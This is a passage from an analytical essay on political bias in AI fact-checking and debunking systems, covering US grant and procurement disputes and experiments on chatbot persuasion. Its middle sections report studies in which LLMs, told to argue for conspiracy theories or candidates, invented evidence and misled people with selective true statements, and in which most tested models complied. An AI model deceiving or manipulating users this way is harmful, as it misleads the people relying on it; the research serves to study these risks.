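Somebody still has to choose the viewpoints and decide which claims count as facts. A government trying to hide an attack on civilians could list the attack as a contested interpretation and put its denial beside it. The *Los Angeles Times* had a milder version of this problem when its AI tool listed a historical excuse for the Klan as an opposing view. Asmolov accepts that legitimate disagreement is hard to separate from falsehoods and bad faith, and he describes the idea as exploratory and largely untested. It offers little protection against a dishonest operator, though it could help an honest one explain a dispute.

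### The dispute over National Science Foundation grants

In the United States, politicians have fought over government funding for corrective systems. On 6 February 2024, the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government, both under Republican control, published a staff report about the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research. They accused the NSF of paying for AI tools that could censor speech far faster than people can. The Washington Times (2024) puts the funding at nearly $40 million, including $13 million for three universities and a software company. The subcommittee subpoenaed the NSF the same day, according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024).

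The University of Michigan received $750,000 for WiseDex, which would help social media companies apply their misinformation rules to posts. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's Course Correct would help journalists find and rebut false claims, and MIT's Search Lit would teach people to judge what they read online.

The College Fix's *NSF paid universities to develop AI censorship tools for social media* quotes the investigators' warning that governments and technology companies could use such tools to shape opinion by "restricting certain viewpoints or promoting others". The warning applies best to WiseDex, because a platform could remove the posts that WiseDex flagged. It applies less well to the other two tools, whose rebuttals and lessons leave the original post in place. But either could still be biased if its designers chose most of its examples from one party. To find out, someone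 would have to compare how each tool handled the two parties' claims, because the size of a grant can't show bias.

Three senior Democrats on the House Science Committee defended the researchers in *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (2024), a statement published by Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. They called the report a "baseless partisan attack" and said that the scientists, some of them students, had faced intimidation and death threats. They also argued that the country needs this research because China, Russia, Iran and North Korea target Americans with disinformation. That is a reason to fund the work, but a funded tool could still treat the parties unequally.

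The government reversed its policy after Trump returned to office. In April 2025, the NSF announced that it would not support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech, and cancelled grants in the field. The cancellations probably gave companies and private donors more say over which tools researchers build next, though they didn't change any existing tool's verdicts.

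### Two principles for the AI that agencies buy

The Trump administration has also set its own standard. In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only LLMs whose developers followed two principles.

"Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The only dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must also not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them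 or can readily find out about them.

The administration justified the order with three examples. One AI model had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings, much as Gemini did with German soldiers. Another had refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but had done so for other races. A third had told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The administration argued that the government should hesitate to regulate what private customers can buy, but should not itself buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology.

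The order makes an exception for judgements that users can find out about, so it is partly a rule against secrecy. It would probably exclude a model with a hidden instruction to ignore sources critical of a politician, like the one an xAI employee gave Grok in February 2025. But a vendor might be able to use an equally partisan instruction and still comply with the order by publishing it, even though few users read system prompts.

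The two principles can also conflict. When Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to prefer true statements, most of the models scored left-leaning opinions higher. A vendor could therefore train for truth, as the order requires, and still produce a model that fails a neutrality test. The ban on building in judgements covers only intentional choices, so this vendor might not have broken it, but an agency that saw the test results might still reject the model.

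### What vendors must disclose and what they risk

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. His memo, M-26-04, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets a minimum that agencies must request from every vendor of an LLM:

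- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency can ask for more information if its planned use calls for it, including system prompts, the kinds of answer that filters block, the methods and results of tests for political bias, and changes made to satisfy foreign governments. A company that resells another developer's model may also have to disclose its own fine-tuning and filters. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights (its parameters) where possible.

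A vendor could supply all four items in the minimum without revealing most of the methods described so far. The two bots in the study by He and colleagues got their political side from a system prompt and a list of news sites, neither of which the vendor would have to mention. Even the longer list depends largely on what the vendor reports about itself. An agency that asks for the system prompt would learn about a hidden instruction, but much less about a slant from apparently harmless training data, like the economics answers that Graham and colleagues used.

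The memo exempts national security systems, such as those used for intelligence and military operations, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where feasible. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses only incidentally for administration. Agencies don't have to apply the requirements to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but they should check whether those models follow the principles. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

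If a vendor breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, and the agency ends its contract, the order requires the agency to charge the vendor the cost of taking the model out of service. Vought tells agencies to make the disclosure requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

Agencies then had to turn the principles into contracts, and some changed what the principles meant. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires that an AI system not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This wording doesn't mention intent, so it could cover accidental slants that the order's ban on intentional judgements would miss. It could also penalise accuracy, because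 party B in the earlier worked example could complain that even the fair checker systematically disfavoured it.

The US Department of Energy's AI vendors must run government-approved tests for political bias and check every year that their systems still comply. If a vendor doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or end the contract. The rules don't yet cover the department's management and operating contracts, because officials found it complicated to apply them to research.

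### How industry's objections changed the main contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, took longer to settle its wording. It published a draft clause in March 2026, a second draft in June and a final version in the autumn. The table shows how the clause's treatment of bias changed.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
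|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows both principles | Ensure that it does | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Ban on building in ideological judgements | Yes, with DEI as an example | Yes, with no example | Removed |
| Government tests for bias | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor's share of the cost of removing a system after termination | No set limit | Limit chosen by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

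The June draft was the strictest about neutrality. It banned contractors from intentionally adding ideological judgements through training data, fine-tuning, retrieval sources or system prompts, according to the law firm Venable (2026). That list covers nearly every method used in the experiments on partisan models. The government could also test a model without warning and keep the test questions secret unless it used the results against the contractor, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Contractors gained some protection, including a right to written notice and time to fix a problem before the government could terminate the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

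Companies objected mainly that the draft would hold them responsible for models they didn't control, since many contractors sell access to a model that another company trained. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, which sells software platforms to government, called this approach irrational and asked the GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, said that companies selling another company's model generally could not guarantee its neutrality. Nvidia warned that the draft would also pass duties down to whoever published an open model, even if the publisher had no relationship with the government and never saw its data.

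The objection about control is a good one because a reseller can write a fair system prompt and choose balanced sources, but it can't see what the developer's reward model learned. An agency would learn little about the model from the reseller's promise of neutrality. But if nobody in the supply chain has to answer for the model, the agency has no way to get a slant corrected.

The GSA accepted much of the criticism. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause applies only when the government is buying AI, not when contractors use it internally. The clause requires reasonable efforts instead of a guarantee, and passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a $2 million order were terminated for cause, the contractor would pay at most $500,000 towards removing the system.

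The answer to Nvidia's objection was narrower. Contractors don't have to pass on the rules about foreign control for fully open models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. This exception doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights.

In other respects, the government kept or extended its power. It can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. It can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It took effect on 19 October 2026, and the GSA still plans a formal rule with another round of public comment.

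The Pentagon issued its own guidance the day after the GSA's clause took effect. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the guidance requires compliance with the order and Vought's memo. It provides templates for choosing which documents a vendor must disclose, requesting them and writing the principles into a contract. Staff can adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. The Pentagon kept the phrase "Unbiased AI Principles" just after the GSA had removed it from most of its clause. A company that sells one model to both may have to meet two different standards.

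### When a government decides what counts as ideological

Supporters of these rules can reasonably say that someone already makes political choices about a model, and that it is usually a company that keeps those choices private. An agency that must see system prompts and test results knows more about a model than one that relies on the vendor's reputation. The government is also a customer, and customers commonly set standards for what they buy. The rules don't ban partisan chatbots from the consumer market.

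But whoever decides what counts as ideological can use a rule against ideology to favour one side. The order's description of DEI, for example, includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and the order doesn't name any comparable idea from the right. Whether employers discriminate without meaning to is partly a factual question, so a model that accurately summarised research on it could seem to break the rule. Vought and the GSA dropped the reference to DEI from their own wording, but the order they are carrying out still contains it.

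*GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, points out a related problem in the March draft, which gave no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. Some companies test whether their systems treat demographic groups differently, as state laws increasingly require. Federal officials might have classed those tests as ideological under the draft, so a company could have broken the federal rule by obeying state law.

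Officials could bias a corrective system without ordering it to give a false answer. Suppose the city of Port Ellery buys a fact-checker for its website under a contract that lets the mayor's office test it for "ideological content" and suspend it at any time. The vendor doesn't know the test questions, but it knows the mayor dislikes hearing that she cut police patrols. The safest course for the vendor is to have the system leave the cuts out of its answers about crime. Every remaining sentence could be accurate, and there would be no record of the city asking for the change.

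The risk depends on how much discretion officials have and how much the vendor needs the contract. Critics of the federal rules think the final clause reduced the risk without removing it. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another rights group, said that an administration with a political agenda could still pressure a vendor by interpreting even the duty to prioritise accuracy and objectivity broadly. He added that the shorter clause leaves less room for this than the drafts did.

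The House investigators made a similar argument in 2024, warning that government-backed AI could restrict some viewpoints and promote others. If that risk is a reason to worry about an NSF grant, it is also a reason to worry about a contract that lets officials suspend a model for its ideology. A future Democratic administration could use the same contract against ideas from the right.

The order and contracts establish that officials have this power, but not that they have used it to change a model's answers. Researchers could check by asking the same political questions of the version a company sells to agencies and its ordinary commercial version. The statistical method that Kröger and Barkett tested could detect a difference between the answers, and a politically balanced panel could judge whether that difference favoured a side. This comparison would miss a change that the company made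 to both versions to please the government, so researchers would also need answers collected before the company won the contract.

Agencies could publish their test questions after each assessment so that outsiders could check whether the questions favoured a side. But vendors could train their models to pass the published questions, so an agency would need new ones each time.

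## The ability to debunk is also an ability to mislead

Some corrective systems go beyond giving a verdict and argue with the user over several messages, answering each objection with more evidence. Such a system may be dual use, because a chatbot that can talk people out of a false belief might also talk them into one if instructed differently. If so, an operator could favour a side just by changing what the chatbot argues for, without a special model or a partisan list of sources.

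### How chatbots came to debunk conspiracy theories

Influential psychological accounts hold that believing conspiracy theories meets a need, which would make evidence nearly useless against them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether earlier corrections had instead failed because they were too weak and too general to answer each believer's own reasons. Some participants talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and it replied with evidence chosen for that person. The others talked with it about something unrelated. The debunking conversations reduced belief by about 20%. The effect lasted at least two months and appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

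In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about problems in the data. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had not applied their screening rules as the article described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Their corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, came out in September with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. The finding therefore looks secure, although the original report was careless.

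Researchers have since tried the method on theories that are just emerging. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter such theories before they become entrenched. In those first days, few published fact-checks may exist to compare with the chatbot's answers, which would give its operator more freedom than usual to mislead.

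Facts seem to matter more than how the conversation is conducted. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the debunking dialogue on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. Argyle notes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that AI persuades less when researchers bar it from using facts. But a chatbot can also mislead people by selecting or inventing facts.

### The same model with the opposite instruction

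A model might be worse at misleading people than at correcting them, because true claims usually have better evidence and people can often tell a strong argument from a weak one. Or it might be just as good, because a model that is free to make things up can say whatever would be most convincing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, compared the two abilities in four studies with 3,996 American adults. They call arguing against a conspiracy theory "debunking" and arguing for it "bunking".

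Each participant described a theory they were unsure about. An LLM screened out people who clearly believed or rejected theirs, and the researchers kept only those who put the chance that it was true between 25% and 75%. Because these participants were unsure, the researchers could choose at random whether to argue for or against the theory, and everyone's belief had room to rise or fall. If they had argued against the theory with believers and for it with sceptics, they couldn't have separated the effect of the argument from the many other differences between the two groups. The results are therefore weaker evidence about people whose minds are made up.

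The participants then exchanged up to ten messages with the model. In three of the studies the two sets of instructions differed only in their goal. Both told the model to argue like a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence. Participants wrote about 120 words in total, while the model wrote between 820 and 1,250 in the first three studies.

The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

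| | Model | Bunking | Debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Study 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Study 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two studies, the effects of bunking and debunking on belief were close enough in size that the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, because the standard model promoted the theories as readily as the altered one. None of the studies included a group that had no persuasive conversation, but rating the same theory twice can't explain why two groups that started with about the same level of belief ended about 25 points apart.

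Debunking was more likely than bunking to produce large changes in belief, an advantage for the truth that the averages don't show. In the first study, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 8% for bunking. Bunking more often persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to give theirs up almost entirely.

Participants didn't notice that the bunking model was less trustworthy. In the first study, they rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5) and its manner as more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it, and they rated the two models as about equally unbiased. The second study had the same pattern. This is some of the best evidence for the fourth premise, that users often cannot see a tilt, since the researchers had told the model to mislead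 them and had allowed it to make up evidence. The comparison favours bunking a little, because someone who half believes a theory will probably find a chatbot that agrees with it more pleasant than one that objects.

Political identity did not reliably change the size of the effects. Ideology was linked to it in the first study but not in the next two. In all three, debunking worked less well on people with a stronger general tendency to believe conspiracy theories. An operator who wanted to mislead conservatives or liberals could therefore expect both to be open to persuasion, at least on subjects they were unsure about.

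The new beliefs were easy to correct. After a bunking conversation, participants read a notice that the AI might have given them false information, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the whole transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by about 18 points in the first study, to about six points below its level before the bunking conversation, and by about 15 points in the second, also to below its original level.

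Few people would get such a correction outside a laboratory. In the experiment, the second model could read the first one's instructions, and it replied within minutes. A partisan operator wouldn't send its users a notice or a transcript, so somebody else would first have to discover what the chatbot had told them.

### An instruction to be accurate

In the third study, Costello and colleagues tested a simple safeguard. They no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Bunking lost more than half its effect, while debunking worked about as well as before.

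An earlier version of the paper, which covers the first three studies, explains part of the drop. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory. Often it started to, then argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by about 14 points. Since belief rose by 4.6 points on average across all the conversations, the other 85% must have raised it by about eight points, two-thirds of the effect in the second study. The instruction therefore worked partly by making the model argue against the theory, but the model was still persuasive, though less so, when it argued for the theory.

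The evidence for this safeguard is less solid than the rest. The researchers did not preregister the third study separately and treat its results as exploratory. They also did not assign the accuracy instruction at random. They compared its results with those of an earlier group, whose average age was 59, while the new group's was 48. Differences between the groups probably aren't the main explanation for the result, though, because they would have to weaken bunking and leave debunking almost unchanged.

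A more serious limit is that the safeguard is a line in the system prompt, which the operator writes. The line would help a newspaper that doesn't want its chatbot to mislead anyone, but another operator could leave it out or write the opposite.

Developers can train a model to refuse, which is a safeguard an operator can't remove. The fourth study, with 1,272 people, tested this on four newer models with their usual safety settings: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2. Costello and colleagues again told the models to argue for or against a theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Only GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead people. Its refusals show that a company can build this safeguard into a capable model, but an operator who meets a refusal can still switch to one of the other three.

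Participants in this study also wrote a social media post about their theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and said how likely they would be to share each. Five LLMs rated how far each post supported the theory, without being told which conversation its writer had taken part in. Debunking had a stronger effect than bunking on what people were willing to post. This may be because people hesitate to endorse a conspiracy theory in public even when they have begun to believe it. If so, debunking's advantage might not extend to ordinary politics, where many people willingly say which side they support. The posts were also hypothetical, so the results show only what people said they would share.

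### Misleading people with true statements

A model that has to argue for a weak theory without inventing anything can still palter, which means mislead someone using only true statements. Costello and colleagues think GPT-4o did this. Even in the quarter of bunking conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief rose by 13.4 points in the first study, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third.

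People did this long before chatbots. American University's *Insights and Impact* recalls a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Millions of people saw the story. The doctor had died and the authorities were investigating, but the vaccine was probably not the cause.

Suppose a chatbot's operator in Port Ellery supports Mayor Hale's challenger and wants voters to think that Hale manipulates the crime figures. When someone asks whether the figures are reliable, the chatbot gives three facts: the mayor appoints the chief of police, the two met in private three weeks before the police changed how they count violent crime, and the city never announced the change.

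All three are true, but the chatbot leaves out that every mayor of Port Ellery appoints the chief, that the two meet every month, and that the city doesn't announce changes of this kind. It also leaves out that the change made Hale's record look worse by adding online threats to the total, so a mayor who wanted to hide crime would be unlikely to ask for it.

A simple calculation shows how much the missing context matters. A fact is evidence for a conclusion only if it is more likely when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Suppose a voter starts with a 10% suspicion that Hale is guilty (odds of 1 to 9) and assumes that each fact is twice as likely if Hale is guilty as if Hale is innocent. Each fact doubles the odds, so three facts raise them to 8 to 9, or 47%. With the context, the voter would see that all three facts are just as likely if Hale is innocent, so the odds would stay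 at 1 to 9. Learning that the change had raised the total would lower them further.

A system that checks claims one by one would mark all three true. It would miss the false conclusion, because the voter inferred it and the chatbot never stated it.

The third study shows that such a check can fail completely. Software extracted the factual claims from each conversation, and an AI model with web access scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). In the earlier version of the paper, claims made under the accuracy instruction averaged 90 for bunking and 91 for debunking. An auditor who saw only those scores would conclude that the two chatbots were equally honest, although one was raising belief in theories that mostly have little support.

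To catch paltering, an auditor has to check what readers conclude. In Port Ellery, the auditor would give the chatbot's answer to one group of residents and a fuller account to another, ask both whether Hale manipulated the figures, and compare their replies. The auditor would still have to decide what belongs in the fuller account, and Hale's opponents could dispute that choice.

### From conspiracy theories to politics

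A conspiracy theory makes a factual claim, usually with poor evidence, whereas an ideology combines facts with values, and people often hold it for decades. Participants in the bunking studies also chose subjects on which they were undecided. Some chose theories about rigged American elections, which overlap with ideology. In the first study, bunking raised belief in these theories by 13.6 points, while debunking lowered it by 5.6 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Only 56 people had chosen the subject, too few to show that political theories are harder to debunk.

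*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence about politics. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 LLMs. In the persuasive conversations, the model argued for a set position on one issue from a politically balanced set of 707. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with a control group. When told to focus on facts and evidence, they moved it by 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

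Those effects are a little smaller than those for conspiracy theories but large for politics, and people hadn't chosen issues they were unsure about. The ability to persuade therefore carries over to politics. It isn't limited to the richest companies either. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about six points to nine, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. By June 2026, AI was more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

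The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight strategies the researchers compared, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Eight strategies are too few to prove that the number of claims caused the difference.

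Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand, one of the researchers, attributes this to models running out of good facts when they have to produce a great many. He doesn't think that lies are more compelling than the truth. According to Argyle, between 15% and 40% of the claims were probably misinformation, depending on the model.

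Even a developer with no political aim could end up with a debunking chatbot that misleads people. Most of these experiments measure success by how far the chatbot changes people's minds. Training a chatbot to score higher on that measure could make it state more falsehoods, and users would have no obvious way to tell, because its answers would look better supported than before.

A companion study, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), tested candidates instead of issues. It randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do. The effect was smaller in the United States, and one of the researchers told 404 Media that Americans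 had already heard more about their candidates (*Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*). That fits the idea that most of the persuasion comes from new facts, and it suggests that a partisan chatbot would have more influence in a contest like Port Ellery's, where voters have heard little, than in a presidential race.

In all three countries, the models that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. 404 Media mentions that right-leaning politicians and members of the public also tend to share more inaccurate information online, so the models could have learned such claims along with the arguments. The rating method could also contribute to the difference, since Lin and colleagues rated the claims with an AI model that they validated against professional fact-checkers, whose neutrality many conservatives reject.

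The imbalance appeared even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the two studies, Vargiu and Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what models know and spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025). Even a truthful model can mislead, because arguments built on accurate claims can leave out important information, a point Rand also made about the political studies in an article republished by The Good Men Project.

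Participants in the election study knew that the AI would try to persuade them and had agreed to talk to it. Nobody has shown that the effects would be as large in a real campaign, where people can ignore a chatbot and rival campaigns answer each other. But a corrective system has the advantage that its users come to it for facts and don't expect it to campaign. In the experiments by He and colleagues, trust in true headlines fell sharply after a wrong verdict, even though most participants could tell which side the bot was on.

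Of the results on conspiracy theories, the protection that accuracy gave is the least likely to carry over to political questions. GPT-4o changed sides in some conversations because the facts it had to use counted against the theory. On whether Port Ellery should hire more police, a model could find plenty of accurate arguments for either answer, and an instruction to be accurate wouldn't stop an operator from choosing which ones voters hear. Refusals may not help either. A request to promote a hoax about the Moon landings is recognisably harmful, but a request to make the case for a candidate looks like ordinary campaign work, and the models that Lin and colleagues used complied with such requests.

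Where the facts favour one side, an accuracy rule will rightly weaken the other side's arguments more. But a model may also know fewer of the good arguments for one party, perhaps because its training data contained fewer of them. The rule would then put that party at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to the truth. An operator who tried to make the two sides equally persuasive might have to allow more false claims from one of them.

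## What political neutrality could mean for a system that must also be accurate

An operator who wants a corrective system to be neutral has to decide what the two sides should receive equally. Giving them equal persuasive force or equal numbers of flags can conflict with accuracy. At least six other definitions of neutrality are in use, some stated openly and others implied by how researchers test models. All have a sensible rationale but fail in some cases.

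### Six definitions of a neutral answer

Political quizzes make models easy to compare, but they treat a score of zero, halfway between left and right, as neutral. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that nobody using these tests argues that zero is neutral. Suppose half of Port Ellery wants 100 more police officers, the other half wants 100 fewer, and a third candidate campaigns for no change. A chatbot that takes the midpoint position, which is no change, is supporting that candidate.

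A model could instead match public opinion, giving each answer as often as the public does. This keeps the developer's views out, but someone must still decide whether to match the city or the country, and the public can be wrong. If homicides fell but 60% of residents believe they rose, the model would misinform most people who ask.

A system that refuses to answer a political question can still favour one side, even though it argues for no one. OpenAI (2025) argues in its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "is itself a form of agenda". For example, if Mayor Hale cut police patrols and a voter asks whether she did, a refusal helps Hale by withholding that fact.

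Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, wants the model to treat opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). It tests this with pairs of requests from opposite sides, and a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. A developer can apply this definition of neutrality without deciding which side is right, but it fails when the evidence strongly favours one side. The grader checks whether both answers offer evidence of similar strength, so a model could lose marks for honestly reporting that one side has little. Anthropic also asks for factual accuracy, but this test doesn't measure it.

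Another approach, which draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, is to present all reasonable views. This gives readers the most information, but Rawls left "reasonable" vague. Wikipedia's policy is more exact. In the version that Vlahos and colleagues used to judge politicians' biographies, an article should present significant views in proportion, separate facts from opinions and avoid exaggerating fringe views. This policy can still fail when little has been published on a subject, because a summary in proportion to the sources will mostly reflect the views of whoever published most.

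Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as the one that opposing groups approve of equally and as highly as possible. They base this on conflict mediation, where neutrality is meant to keep both sides trusting the same source. They group people by their position on the issue, so the definition doesn't assume that every dispute divides left from right. One weakness is that a group can gain by being hard to please. If Hale's supporters disapprove of any answer that treats the challenger fairly, the answer that both sides approve of equally shifts in Hale's favour.

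### Is neutrality impossible?

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several arguments that no AI system can achieve it. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so adopting it already means taking a position. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, a philosophy paper they draw on, makes the same point about governments, because no justification for neutral politics will be neutral towards someone who wants a theocracy. That is true, but just as a referee can believe in fair play without favouring a team, a checker can value tolerance and still judge Hale and the challenger by one standard, unless one of them campaigns against tolerance.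 Fisher and colleagues concede something similar, that a neutral justification of political principles may be possible for people who accept such values. Anthropic also admits, in the constitution it wrote for Claude, that its approach is not fully neutral between ethical positions.

They also say that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderate views are political positions too. Iwasa illustrates the difficulty with a numerical example. If one person wants −4 units of some public good and another wants 6, the state can provide 1, which is five units from what each wants. If a third person wants exactly 1, that choice favours the third person, and no number is equally far from all three. This is a serious problem for the quiz definition, but it matters much less to a fact-checker, who can apply the same false alarm rate to three parties or ten without finding a midpoint between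 them.

They argue that inaction favours the stronger side. Iwasa discusses a father whose two children are quarrelling. If he stays out of it, the older child wins. But the philosopher Joseph Raz, whose work Iwasa defends, used this example to separate neutrality from fairness, since the father's neutrality is unfair to the weaker child. Raz also argued that both helping and not helping can count as neutral, depending on the baseline. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the baseline is what the parties could reasonably expect. Iwasa objects that people's expectations differ. That is a fair point about wars and welfare policy, but the operator of a fact-checker can reduce the problem by publishing in advance which questions the system will answer. A refusal that protects Hale would then visibly break those rules.

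Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can verify neutrality, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and intentions are hidden. Gaus notes in *Liberal Neutrality* that philosophers regularly distinguish between neutral reasons and neutral effects. It is easier for an auditor to check whether a corrective system makes the same errors at the same rate on both parties' claims than to verify either kind of neutrality. Neutral effects may not be desirable. Stray and colleagues observe that a system that never changed anyone's political opinion would have to hide the facts most likely to change it.

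The last argument is that neutrality is technically impossible. People select the training data and rate the answers, so their biases enter the model. LLMs also vary their wording, so even a model that is neutral on average will sometimes give a slanted answer. But Fisher and colleagues themselves call removing bias an unsolved research problem, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. Occasional slants that cancel out also don't amount to a tilt, because a tilt has to be systematic.

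Together, these arguments rule out a system that is neutral between all values and affects everyone equally. A system could still judge rival parties' factual claims by the same standard, which is much of what critics of fact-checkers ask for.

### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues still consider neutrality worth pursuing. They quote Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight techniques for approximating it. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system, and one to all the systems people can choose from.

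| Level | Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | Withholds information people may need |
| Answer | Avoidance | Giving related facts but no direct answer | Can confuse users or hint at a view |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Can make weak views look as credible as strong ones |
| Answer | Output transparency | Taking a side and labelling it | The biased content can still do harm |
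| System | Uniform neutrality | Answering alike whoever asks, and alike about comparable subjects | Leaves little room for personal needs |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own politics | Reinforces what users already believe |
| System | System transparency | Documenting the system's biases | Reveals bias without removing it |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Offering systems with different biases | Contradictory answers, and more room for unsafe systems |

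Several of these forms of neutrality suit a general chatbot better than a fact-checker. Under reflective neutrality, Hale's supporters and opponents would get different accounts of the same crime figures, which defeats the purpose of a correction. Uniform neutrality is more useful, since the verdict on a claim shouldn't depend on who asks. But Fisher and colleagues extend it to expressing similar sentiment about Trump and Obama. A system that did this for every pair of politicians would misdescribe any pair whose records differed.

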